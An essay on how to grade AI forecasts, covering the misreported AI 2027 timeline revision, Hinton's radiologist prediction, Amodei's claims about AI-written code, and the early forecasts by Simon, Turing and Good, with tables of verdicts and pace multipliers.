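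The dates that reporters took from the website came from running the model once, with every assumption set to its median. Such a run does not necessarily produce the median date. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a run with median assumptions finishes in two years. But the chance that both stages are short is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is eleven years. The AI Futures Project warns that the date from a run with median assumptions and the median date sometimes differ significantly in its model.

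So a reader in January 2026 could have arrived at very different figures for the "delay", depending on which pair of dates they compared.

| Comparison | Before | After | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo on automated coding | 2027 | 2029 | About 2 years |
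| Old and new models' dates for a "superhuman coder", on Lifland's settings | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the growth assumed | December 2031 | 3¼ to 5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode against the new model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

A superhuman coder, the older model's main milestone, is an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers many times faster. The first four rows each compare roughly like with like. The last row is the one that Voss's article presents as a change in Kokotajlo's median.

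The Independent's article is more careful than its headline, but it shows how a reporter can include nearly all the right information and still mislead. It correctly describes 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and gives his current estimate as around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. But it then compares 2027 with the new model's dates. It says the model predicts "about a three-year delay to the process", with superintelligence in 2034. Three years before 2034 is 2031, which matches nothing in the original scenario. The three-year figure seems to come from the group's announcement, where it referred to automated coding. (A reader's comment under the announcement quotes that figure; the text now says three to five years.) The newspaper also presented Kokotajlo's remarks as an explanation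 of the December revision, although the AI Futures Project dates them to November.

We can't use these articles to estimate how often reporters get AI forecasts wrong. The AI Futures Project listed them because it objected to them, and it had no reason to list accurate ones.

### Why the dates moved

Voss also gives a reason for the change, "slower-than-expected real-world AI development and practical scaling limits". This is partly right, because Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. But the December announcement attributes most of the shift to repairs to the model. It breaks down the five-year gap between the old and new dates for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, as follows.

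| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can automate coding fully | About 2 years later |
| New estimates of various parameters, mostly about the growth in task length | About 1 year later |
| Slower expected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counts as an input to progress | About 1 year later |

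Part of the first change came from fixing a bug, and part from accounting for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Only about seven months of the five years came from AI systems' measured progress being slower than the old settings implied.

The dates moved mainly because the group found faults in its earlier model, so a grader should treat the change as better evidence about how far to trust that model than about whether AI has stalled. Critics of *AI 2027* might reasonably think this is worse for its authors than the version in the press.

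### Did the title invite it?

It is easy to see why reporters thought *AI 2027* was forecasting AGI in 2027. The title was an odd choice if the group didn't want to give that impression. *AI 2027* also divides its story into dated chapters and opens with the words "We predict", while the median of 2028 was in a footnote.

The team says that 2027 was a defensible choice and that they were open about it. It was still Kokotajlo's mode, and Lifland says nearly everyone on the team thought it was at or near the most likely year. They considered moving the story a year later, but decided this would take a lot of work and change none of its implications. Alexander wrote more bluntly that it "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo later said that he had explained the difference between his median and his mode to the journalist Kevin Roose, and hadn't expected people to make so much of it. In November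 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's introduction, which reporters could have read in January, saying that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

The title justifies saying that the scenario put AGI in 2027, but not subtracting 2027 from a different kind of date and calling the result a delay. The group is partly to blame for this mistake. It concedes that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also announced a shift of three to five years in "our median", although the detailed comparison behind that figure used one author's settings.

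Readers who went straight to the announcement also had trouble. One who admired the scenario wrote in a comment to the AI Futures Project that the headline was "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031", and that they trusted the forecasters less after such a drastic change. When another reader made the same comparison, one of the authors, apparently Kokotajlo, replied that "for me the shift is more like from 2027 to 2029". That reply is about automated coding, so it doesn't contradict his median of 2028 for AGI, but someone who saw only the reply could easily think it did.

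### The sixfold speedup

Critics who set out to check forecasts carefully can make the same sort of mistake. The blogger Dan Luu did so in a long review of futurists' predictions, which included some criticism of a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Her report, usually called "biological anchors", estimated when transformative AI would arrive by asking how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. Transformative AI means AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. (Even the AI Futures Project's December post describes this as a forecast of AGI, and leaves the correct term to a footnote.)

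Luu argued that the report's conclusions depended too heavily on a guess about how much computer hardware would improve. As evidence, he wrote that making computers six times faster raised the chance of transformative AI from 34% to 52%. That would be a strange result, because a sixfold improvement is small by the standards of computing and shouldn't change a long-run forecast so much.

He had taken the figures from another critic, who writes under the name Nostalgebraist. The 52% was based on "a 6x extra speedup", and the 34% on no speedup at all. This sixfold speedup was on top of a 144-fold one, so the two percentages were for computers that differed in speed by a factor of 864. A commenter on a discussion of Luu's review worked this out and gave a third figure.

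| Improvement in hardware | Chance of transformative AI |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 144 × 6, or 864 times | 52% |
| 144 × 60,000, or about 8.6 million times | 78% |

The chance rises by about 6 percentage points for each tenfold improvement between the first and second rows, and by about 6.5 between the second and third. This is expected because the report spreads the arrival of transformative AI over roughly twenty tenfold increases in computing. On Luu's reading, each tenfold improvement would have added about 23 points, nearly four times as many.

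The commenter disclosed that he was married to Cotra, which is a reason to be cautious about his opinion of her report but not about his multiplication. Luu added a correction to his review after another participant pointed out the error to him on Twitter.

The correction removed Luu's most striking evidence but didn't settle the wider argument. The forecast probability still ranges from 34% to 78% depending on how far hardware improves, and the commenter agreed that this difference was significant. He answered that the hardware range behind it was enormous, a factor of several million, and that physics and ordinary trends in technology narrow it. Luu could still reply that the forecast depends a good deal on how far hardware will improve, which nobody knows.

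In the same review, Luu had complained that "almost no one actually reads what they're citing". His concern was justified. He had read Nostalgebraist's post, but the figures were Cotra's. The commenter usefully suggested that when a model seems to produce a nonsensical number, people should consider whether someone has misunderstood the model before concluding that it is nonsense.

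## What event was predicted: a capability, its use or its effect?

Luu's mistake was about a number, and he could correct it once someone explained what the number measured. But a grader can have the right words and numbers and still not know whether a forecast came true, because the words may fit several events. "AI will replace translators by 2030" could be about how well machines translate, who gets the work, or how many people still earn a living as translators. These changes can happen years apart, and some may never happen.

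### The clairvoyance test

A grader who turns a forecast into a specific question can use decision analysts' clairvoyance test to check whether the question is clear enough. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant, whom Ronald Howard described in 1988 as someone with access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. She knows every fact but has no judgment. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what it means.

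*'Operationalizable' questions*, a guide for people who propose forecasting questions, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that is too vague. A clairvoyant who knew the future size of every economy and navy would still have to ask which of these measures we care about.

"AI will translate as well as professionals by 2030" fails too. This version passes: "By the end of 2030, the editors of a named newspaper will compare 200 articles translated from Japanese by a machine and by accredited translators, without knowing which is which, and will prefer the machine's version at least half the time." The clairvoyant can answer yes or no, but she would also say no if the editors never made the comparison, so the grader should decide beforehand how to handle that case. The record should also note that the grader chose Japanese, newspaper articles and the 50% threshold,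 because the forecaster might have chosen differently.

This version is about a capability, meaning how well a system performs a task. It doesn't cover whether anyone uses the system or how that use affects jobs and output. Machines could win the comparison in 2029, publishers could give them most of the work in 2033, and cheap translation could become so popular that more people work as translators in 2040 than today.

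| Reading of "AI will replace translators by 2030" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Capability: machines translate as well as professionals | True, a year early |
| Use: publishers give machines most of the work | Missed by three years |
| Effect: fewer people work as translators | False, at least up to 2040 |

A capability, its use and its effect needn't come in that order. Publishers might switch to a worse translator because it is cheap. Students might avoid a profession because they have heard that AI will replace it, shrinking the profession before machines could do the work. Some forecasts combine several kinds of event. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and change how much companies produce.

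### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, has posted a video, so Hinton's words are easy to check. The podcast Data Skeptic identifies the event as the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference.

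Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) was "going to do better" than radiologists, because it would get a lot more experience. He added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Hinton forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists by November 2021, or perhaps by November 2026, and advised people to stop training radiologists. Gans separates the forecast from the advice in much the same way, and points out that Hinton was an expert on the subject of the forecast but not on many of the things the advice depended on.

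Hinton's forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists fails the clairvoyance test, because someone who could see the future would still have to ask what it was supposed to do better. His reason suggests that he meant reading images, since the system would get more experience with those. It is still unclear whether deep learning had to beat radiologists at spotting one disease in one kind of scan or at reading everything that reaches them in a day.

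On the broader reading, the evidence from 2025 is against him. Gans quotes an article by Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models are built to detect one kind of abnormality in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and ask each the right question. Gans concludes that AI is a long way from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for.

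Knowable Magazine was more generous in 2026, writing that doctors now have an AI colleague that "matches or exceeds their performance". But the 43 clinical trials it mentions were of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. They found that doctors with AI spotted more polyps than doctors without it, and didn't compare AI with radiologists. The article also gives a hypothetical example in which AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz used it to argue that the radiologist would still catch some of the nodules that the AI missed.

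According to the same article, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them (roughly 1,050) for radiology. In June 2026, Hinton said there were "of the order of a hundred" approved systems for interpreting scans. His estimate was far too low, although some of the 1,050 do other things, such as drafting reports or flagging urgent cases. Clearance allows companies to sell these devices, but it doesn't show that they read scans better than radiologists do, or how often hospitals use them.

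According to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Critics cite this figure most readily, but it is weak evidence of how well AI reads scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals would have to keep radiologists even if software read scans better.

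Jobs might not fall much even without the rule. Gans reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, and they spend the rest on work such as supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If AI took over all diagnosis, the task Hinton had in mind, hospitals would need two-thirds as many radiologists for the same number of cases. If the number of cases also grew by 25%, as radiology caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, and the other work grew with it, hospitals would need 1.25 × ⅔, or about 83%, as many radiologists as before, a loss of about one job in six.

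Here are the verdicts on four readings of the forecast.

| Event | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists at spotting particular findings | Capability | Probably true for some findings |
| AI reads a radiologist's whole range of images better | Capability | Missed in 2021, and Mousa's evidence suggests that it was still far off in 2025 |
| Radiologists stop reading scans | Use | Missed |
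| The number of radiologists falls | Effect | False in the United States |

Only the first two fit what Hinton said. The second is the fairer test, because he compared deep learning with radiologists in general and didn't name particular diseases. By that test, he was wrong about the five years and looks likely to be wrong about the ten.

Hinton's advice against training new radiologists turned out badly, though advice can't be true or false. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him and started in 2016 would have finished around 2021 or 2022 and found plenty of work. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Hinton also said there were already plenty of radiologists, which was supposed to make the advice safe even if AI took ten years. That was the weakest part of what he said, because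 it required knowing how many scans doctors would order and what else radiologists do.

Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine. He reasons that if AI hasn't displaced people in a job that looked so exposed, we should be more confident that it won't displace people elsewhere. But he also says that AI can so far do only a small part of the reading in radiology, so we can infer little from how well the profession is doing about what would happen to a job that AI could do nearly all of.

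### How the claim became the end of a profession

By 2026 many writers were judging Hinton by an event he hadn't named. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Hinton declared AI would soon "kill the radiology profession", although the article's next paragraph gives his claim about performance, including the mention of ten years. Knowable Magazine says he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In September 2026 Townhall, a conservative American website, wrote that he had predicted radiologists "would no longer be a profession", and used his error to argue against regulating AI.

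People who set out to test the forecast have changed it too. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online scorecard, quotes the sentence about performance but leaves out the ten years, gives 2021 as the due date, and marks the forecast incorrect because the number of radiologists has grown. A question on a discussion site, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, keeps the ten years and sensibly sets aside any legal requirement for a human doctor. But it takes the forecast to mean that radiologists "should be completely replaceable" by November 2026, which is a different claim, because a system could read every image better than a radiologist and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

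Hinton has also changed his prediction. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He gave a longer account in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he recalled predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". That claim about use is harder to satisfy than his original one, because hospitals can go on paying people to read scans long after a machine can do it better.

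| Version | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton in 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | Capability |
| Hinton in 2026 | Radiologists no longer read scans | Use |
| Discussion site | AI could replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements | Capability, for the whole job |
| Knowable Magazine | Computers replace radiologists | Use and effect |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez and Townhall | The profession ends | Effect |

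In the interview Hinton called it "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. He said demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when AI makes them cheaper to read. He had also misunderstood the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans.

Both reasons explain well why hospitals still need so many radiologists, and therefore why his advice was wrong, but they don't explain why AI took longer than five years to outperform radiologists at reading scans, which is what he forecast. About that he said only that he had been "way early". He still expects AI to do nearly all the reading "in the end", with radiologists consulted in a few tricky cases, but he no longer gives a date, so nobody can ever show that the new forecast is wrong.

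He told Big Technology that he hadn't thought of the prediction as a public statement because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". The video shows him on a conference stage, where he mentions that he had already said the same thing at a hospital and that it was poorly received. He may have been remembering the earlier occasion.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of "the code" in computer programming. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it. He expected AI to reach 90% between June and September 2025, and thought it might reach "essentially all" around March 2026.

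The clairvoyant would want to know which code he meant, and might also ask what counts as writing it, since an engineer may rewrite half of what an AI has drafted. The verdict can depend entirely on which code is counted. For example, a company might produce 80,000 lines of single-use scripts in a month and merge 20,000 lines into its products. If AI writes 95% of the scripts and 70% of the merged code, it writes 90% of the total.

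| Denominator | Lines written by AI | Share | Has AI reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's code | 76,000 + 14,000 of 100,000 | 90% | Yes |
| The company's merged code | 14,000 of 20,000 | 70% | No |
| All code in the world, if such companies write 1% of it and AI writes 30% of the rest | | About 31% | No |

In a post from late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that he thought the 90% forecast hadn't come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". He estimated that AI was probably writing a majority of the committed code at Anthropic (code that engineers save to a project's shared history) and a larger share of code such as single-use scripts. These are an outsider's estimates, but they are enough for rough verdicts on the September 2025 deadline.

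| Denominator | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | AI was probably short of 90% even at a company that builds it | A miss |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts | More than the share of committed code, but no figure | Unsettled |
| Committed or merged code at Anthropic | "Probably a majority" | Probably a miss |

Amodei's wording favors the first row. He said "the code", without mentioning Anthropic, and his next sentence was about "a world" in which AI writes nearly all of it. Limiting the forecast to his own company is generous to him, and even then it has a chance of being right only if the scripts are counted.

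The twelve-month prediction is harder to score, because he said only that we "may" be in such a world. The share AI was writing in March 2026 couldn't by itself show that he was wrong to call this possible. The earlier claim had its own dates and was softened only by "I think", so the later deadline doesn't make it correct.

Even if the prediction had clearly come true, it would have been about use, not effect. Greenblatt considers the share of lines a poor measure for this reason. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude, the company's AI, was speeding them up by only 20–40%, according to results published with a new model in 2025, when it was already writing much of their code. That is far less than the twofold speedup that AI writing half the code might suggest, or the tenfold speedup that 90% might suggest, because engineers also have to decide what to build, check the result and go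 to meetings. These are self-reports from people who work for the company that sells Claude, which if anything makes the low numbers more believable.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made a much larger forecast in the same month, in its recommendations to the White House on AI policy. Its blog post about them said, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt noticed that the recommendations were more cautious, saying such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post credited the forecast to an essay in which Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic itself had dropped the hedges before any reporter wrote about the forecast.

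Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do at a computer. It could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and the hardware used to train it could run millions of copies. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even a clairvoyant who could see the future would have trouble judging whether an AI was "smarter" across "most relevant fields".

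Greenblatt therefore asked what work a system like that would have to be capable of doing. He came up with three kinds of automation:

- AI research and development, with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would manage it
- the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, for nearly any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs, or parts of jobs, that people can do remotely

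All of these are capabilities, so the forecast would still be true if a company kept the system secret or regulators forbade its use. Greenblatt also allowed for limited computing power, so the AI wouldn't have to do all this work everywhere at once.

He will count the forecast as clearly false if AIs obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, since "early 2027" would more naturally mean the first few months of the year. A grader who adopts his tests also needs a rule for partial success. If an AI could automate AI research but not most office work, it wouldn't fully match Amodei's description, but the forecast wouldn't count as clearly false either.

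Greenblatt wanted to learn something before 2027, but Anthropic had published no forecasts for the months in between, other than Amodei's about code. He therefore worked backward to find what 2026 would have to look like if progress was fairly smooth. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at its June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months therefore had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, or about 60% of the time.

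| Date | Speedup of an AI company's research engineers | Engineering tasks that AIs usually complete |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half of human work |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | | AIs do all or nearly all research engineering |

In the rest of this timeline, AIs take over AI research in February 2027 and the company finishes powerful AI in March. Greenblatt himself expected much slower progress. He thought AIs at the end of 2026 would be roughly where the timeline had them in March 2026. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above the trends he saw in late 2025.

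He also wrote down in advance which results would count against him, which makes his post unusually fair to the other side. If June 2026 looked like the June in the table, he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went the way he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit that its forecast was wrong.

The forecast can't be judged yet because its deadline hasn't passed. An event predicted by a certain date may happen early, but the prediction fails only if the date passes without it. A grader can use Greenblatt's milestones to judge whether progress is on track, but they are his reconstruction, and Anthropic never agreed to them. If AIs fell short of the September 2026 milestones, powerful AI by March would be less likely but still possible, since a breakthrough could close the gap. Greenblatt also concedes that the speedups are hard to check from outside. His 6% estimate dates from late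 2025, so it doesn't account for what happened in 2026 and shouldn't be quoted as if it did.

### When a precise test misses the point

A forecaster can object that tests like these are precise about the wrong thing. Amodei may have meant that programmers' jobs were about to change, which a count of lines doesn't measure. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that anyone can settle tend to be about smaller things than the ones people mostly care about. For example, Spanish bond yields are easy to look up, but they are weak evidence of whether the eurozone will survive. Critics of forecasting tournaments similarly object that questions are chosen because they are easy to settle rather than because they matter.

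Tests of automation can mislead because new technology often replaces a service with something different instead of doing the old work, as Sempere describes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Portable music players didn't automate concert halls, and an entrepreneur might design a restaurant around machines without automating any existing one. A general forecast that machines would take over restaurants could therefore be right even if a test based on the work of today's waiters and cooks counted it as wrong.

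If the wording is loose, forecasters and graders end up talking about different things. Sempere's fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operational definitions of "human-level AGI". The usual remedy is to use several imperfect tests together. Tetlock suggested clusters of small questions that each bear on a large one. To find out whether China was becoming more aggressive, he would ask about things such as naval clashes, fishing rights, arms sales and defense spending.

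Margaret Levi, who was at Tetlock's talk, doubted that such events would necessarily add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed that they might not, but thought they should still shift the debate toward one side. How far a result shifts it depends on how much more likely that result would be if one side was right than if the other was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threefold speedup of engineers by mid-2026 had an 80% chance if powerful AI was coming in early 2027, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Seeing the speedup would then multiply the odds of powerful AI by eight. A result that was equally likely either way wouldn't change the odds, however precisely we measured it.

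Tetlock would prefer that the opposing camps write the questions themselves and say in advance how much the answers would change their minds. That isn't possible with most old predictions, but a grader can at least ask a living forecaster what they meant. Greenblatt, for example, invited corrections in case he had misunderstood what Anthropic was predicting.

When no set of facts seems to capture the idea, a grader can put the question to a panel. Tetlock's example was to forecast whether experts would say at the end of 2016 that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. The clairvoyant can answer this even if nobody has defined "aggressive", because she knows how the panel will vote. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a related method for topics that are hard to score objectively, in which forecasters predict one another's judgments.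 But a panel may share a popular misreading. If its members knew Hinton's forecast only from the commentary of 2026, they would probably judge it by whether radiology still exists.

Using several tests takes more work, and Sempere warns that very similar questions can be dull to forecast. Several tests also give a biased grader more verdicts to choose from. An admirer of Amodei could report only the share that includes throwaway scripts, and a critic only the share of all the code in the world. The grader should choose the reading closest to the forecaster's words before looking at the results, then report the others next to it. The grader should not average the verdicts into one score. Two of the three verdicts on Amodei's forecast are about Anthropic, so an average would give that company's code twice the weight of everyone's code.

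## When has a timeframe been missed, and by how much?

Geoffrey Hinton now thinks that his radiology forecast was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A grader needs different evidence to judge each. It is easy to check whether a deadline passed without the event, but nobody can be sure the direction was right until the event happens. If AI outperforms radiologists on their whole range of images in 2031, Hinton will have been right about the direction and ten years late. Until then, the claim that he was late but right in the end is a new forecast with no date.

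Sceptics can also be right about timing and wrong about direction. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The committee was right about timing, on any sensible reading of "immediate". Writers who retell the report as saying that machines would never translate attribute to it a false prediction about direction that it didn't make.

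### Four kinds of horizon

What counts as a miss depends on the kind of horizon.

| Horizon | Example | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Simon in 1957: "within ten years" | The date passes without the event |
| Interval | I. J. Good in 1970: 1994, give or take ten years | The event comes before the interval, or the interval ends without it |
| Median date | AI researchers in 2023: a 50% chance by 2047 | No single date |
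| Loose phrase | Minsky in 1967: "within a generation" | The latest reasonable reading passes |

If a forecast's median was 2030 and the event happens in 2033, the forecast has hardly failed, though people often treat a median as a deadline. The late arrival would count much more heavily against a forecaster who had also been 90% sure the event would happen by 2031.

For a loose phrase, the grader has to choose the latest reasonable date before checking the outcome. Some phrases have no such date. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted what machines would do "in a visible future", so there is no date by which his prediction would have failed.

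### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon set a clear deadline for his other predictions in that talk. He expected them "to be realized within the next ten years", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Four decades later, in *Re: citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon told a professor who had asked for the source that there were four predictions, which he had made at a meeting in 1957 and published with Allen Newell in 1958. The deadline was therefore 1967, although people who know only the published version often count from 1958.

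| Prediction for the next ten years | Verdict in 1967 |
|---|---|
| A digital computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | A miss |
| A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A miss |
| A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Unsettled |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | A miss, though psychology was moving that way |

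The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. Mac Hack, the program that beat Dreyfus in 1967, played at the level of a club amateur. The forecast was wrong despite its condition about the rules, because no program of the time would have come near the title even if allowed to compete.

Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, but people disagreed about whether the predicted event had happened. A participant in an online discussion that October thought it "arguably" had, although the match was not for an official title. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, disagreed, because IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. That is a fair reading of "world's chess champion", but it would make the event only a few years later,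 since programs soon became stronger than every human player.

The pace multiplier measures how late a forecast event was. It is the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. For an event that has happened, this equals the forecast time divided by the actual time. Simon allowed ten years for chess and it took forty, so the pace was 10/40, or 0.25. Counting from 1958 gives 10/39, or 0.26. A ratio is more useful than the number of years late when forecasts have different horizons, because being thirty years late is much worse for a ten-year forecast than for a hundred-year one, where the pace would be 100/130, or 0.77.

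The multiplier is greater than 1 when a forecast was too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 an AI seemed to have solved one. If the proof holds up (Todd says validation could take years), an event that researchers placed about 29 years away took less than two, which gives a multiplier of around 17. Because 2054 was a median, the researchers also gave the event some chance of coming much earlier, so its early arrival doesn't mean they missed a deadline.

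Simon and Newell were right that computers would eventually beat the best human chess players, and others could see this before 1997. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still unbeaten, calls the ten-year forecast a gross underestimate of the difficulty but says that "inevitably the humans must concede".

The theorem prediction was also late, but how late depends on what counts. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which would give a pace of 10/39. A grader who considers the conjecture too minor might wait for the results of 2026, which would make the pace 10/69, or about 0.14. People posed the problems in both cases, so a grader who also requires the computer to "discover" the theorem could argue that the event still hasn't clearly happened.

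Simon named no critics for the music prediction, so it is unclear whether it came true. It was also close to describing something that already existed. In the same talk, he mentioned that a computer in Illinois was composing music and that "a competent judge" had found the result aesthetically interesting. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to work out a piece for ten instruments from rules he had written. Critics have taken his music seriously, but many would say that Xenakis, rather than the computer, wrote the piece.

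The psychology prediction failed because of the word "most", but Simon and Newell were right about where much of the subject was going. In 1967, many psychologists still studied behavior, personality or therapy without reference to programs. But that year Ulric Neisser published *Cognitive Psychology*, the textbook that gave a growing field its name, and compared the study of the mind to working out how a computer has been programmed.

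### Turing's fifty years

In his email, Simon said that the four predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test. Turing made his own forecast about that test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he described a game in which someone exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

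People tend to shorten Turing's prediction to say that machines would pass for human by 2000. That sounds harder than the original, which required a machine to fool the questioner only three times in ten.

A good home computer in 2000 had about as much memory as Turing specified, but nobody had a program that could use it to hold a convincing conversation. In the 1990s, the contest judge quoted earlier needed only a couple of questions to spot the programs. The forecast was therefore a miss. The word "about" might excuse a delay of five or even ten years, but the first serious claim of success came 14 years late. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled 33% of its judges in five-minute conversations. There were only thirty judges, and the chatbot would have fallen short of Turing's figure if two more had spotted it.

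*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides much better evidence. Participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. Without those instructions, they picked the model 36% of the time and were right 64% of the time, which also meets Turing's standard.

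The experiment differs from Turing's forecast in several ways. The participants were students and paid volunteers recruited online, who may or may not be "average" questioners. Turing first described his game with a man and a woman, and scholars still disagree about whether he wanted the machine to imitate a woman or just a person. The biggest difference is storage. The other successful model, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training). At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, 6,500 times what Turing thought would be enough. Computers in 2000 did have the storage he predicted, but he seems to have badly underestimated how much the game would require.

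If we date the event to 2025, the pace is 50/75, or 0.67. This is a lower limit, because an earlier system might have succeeded if someone had tested it.

Turing also gave a much later date in a BBC discussion in January 1952. The mathematician Max Newman asked him when a machine would stand any chance with no questions barred, and he answered "at least 100 years". That sounds like a harder test than a five-minute conversation with an average questioner, so the answer may not have been a retreat from his 1950 forecast, and a grader should record the two separately.

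### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, returned to the subject repeatedly, and Muehlhauser collected four of the dates Good predicted.

| Year | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that can redesign itself and sets off an explosion in science | 1978 |
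| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Muehlhauser says that by 1970 Good had pushed his dates back. This is true compared with 1962. Over those eight years his date moved back by sixteen, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962. But his 1965 and 1970 forecasts are consistent, because someone who expects a machine around 1994 should also think it more likely than not by 2000.

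Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by November 2026, so the last three forecasts all failed. We can't yet say by how much, but we can put an upper limit on their pace. The 1962 forecast allowed 16 years and at least 64 have passed, so its pace is at most 16/64, or 0.25. For the 1970 forecast, the limit is 24/56, or about 0.43. The later forecast looks better partly because less time has passed since it was made, and both limits will keep falling until someone builds the machine.

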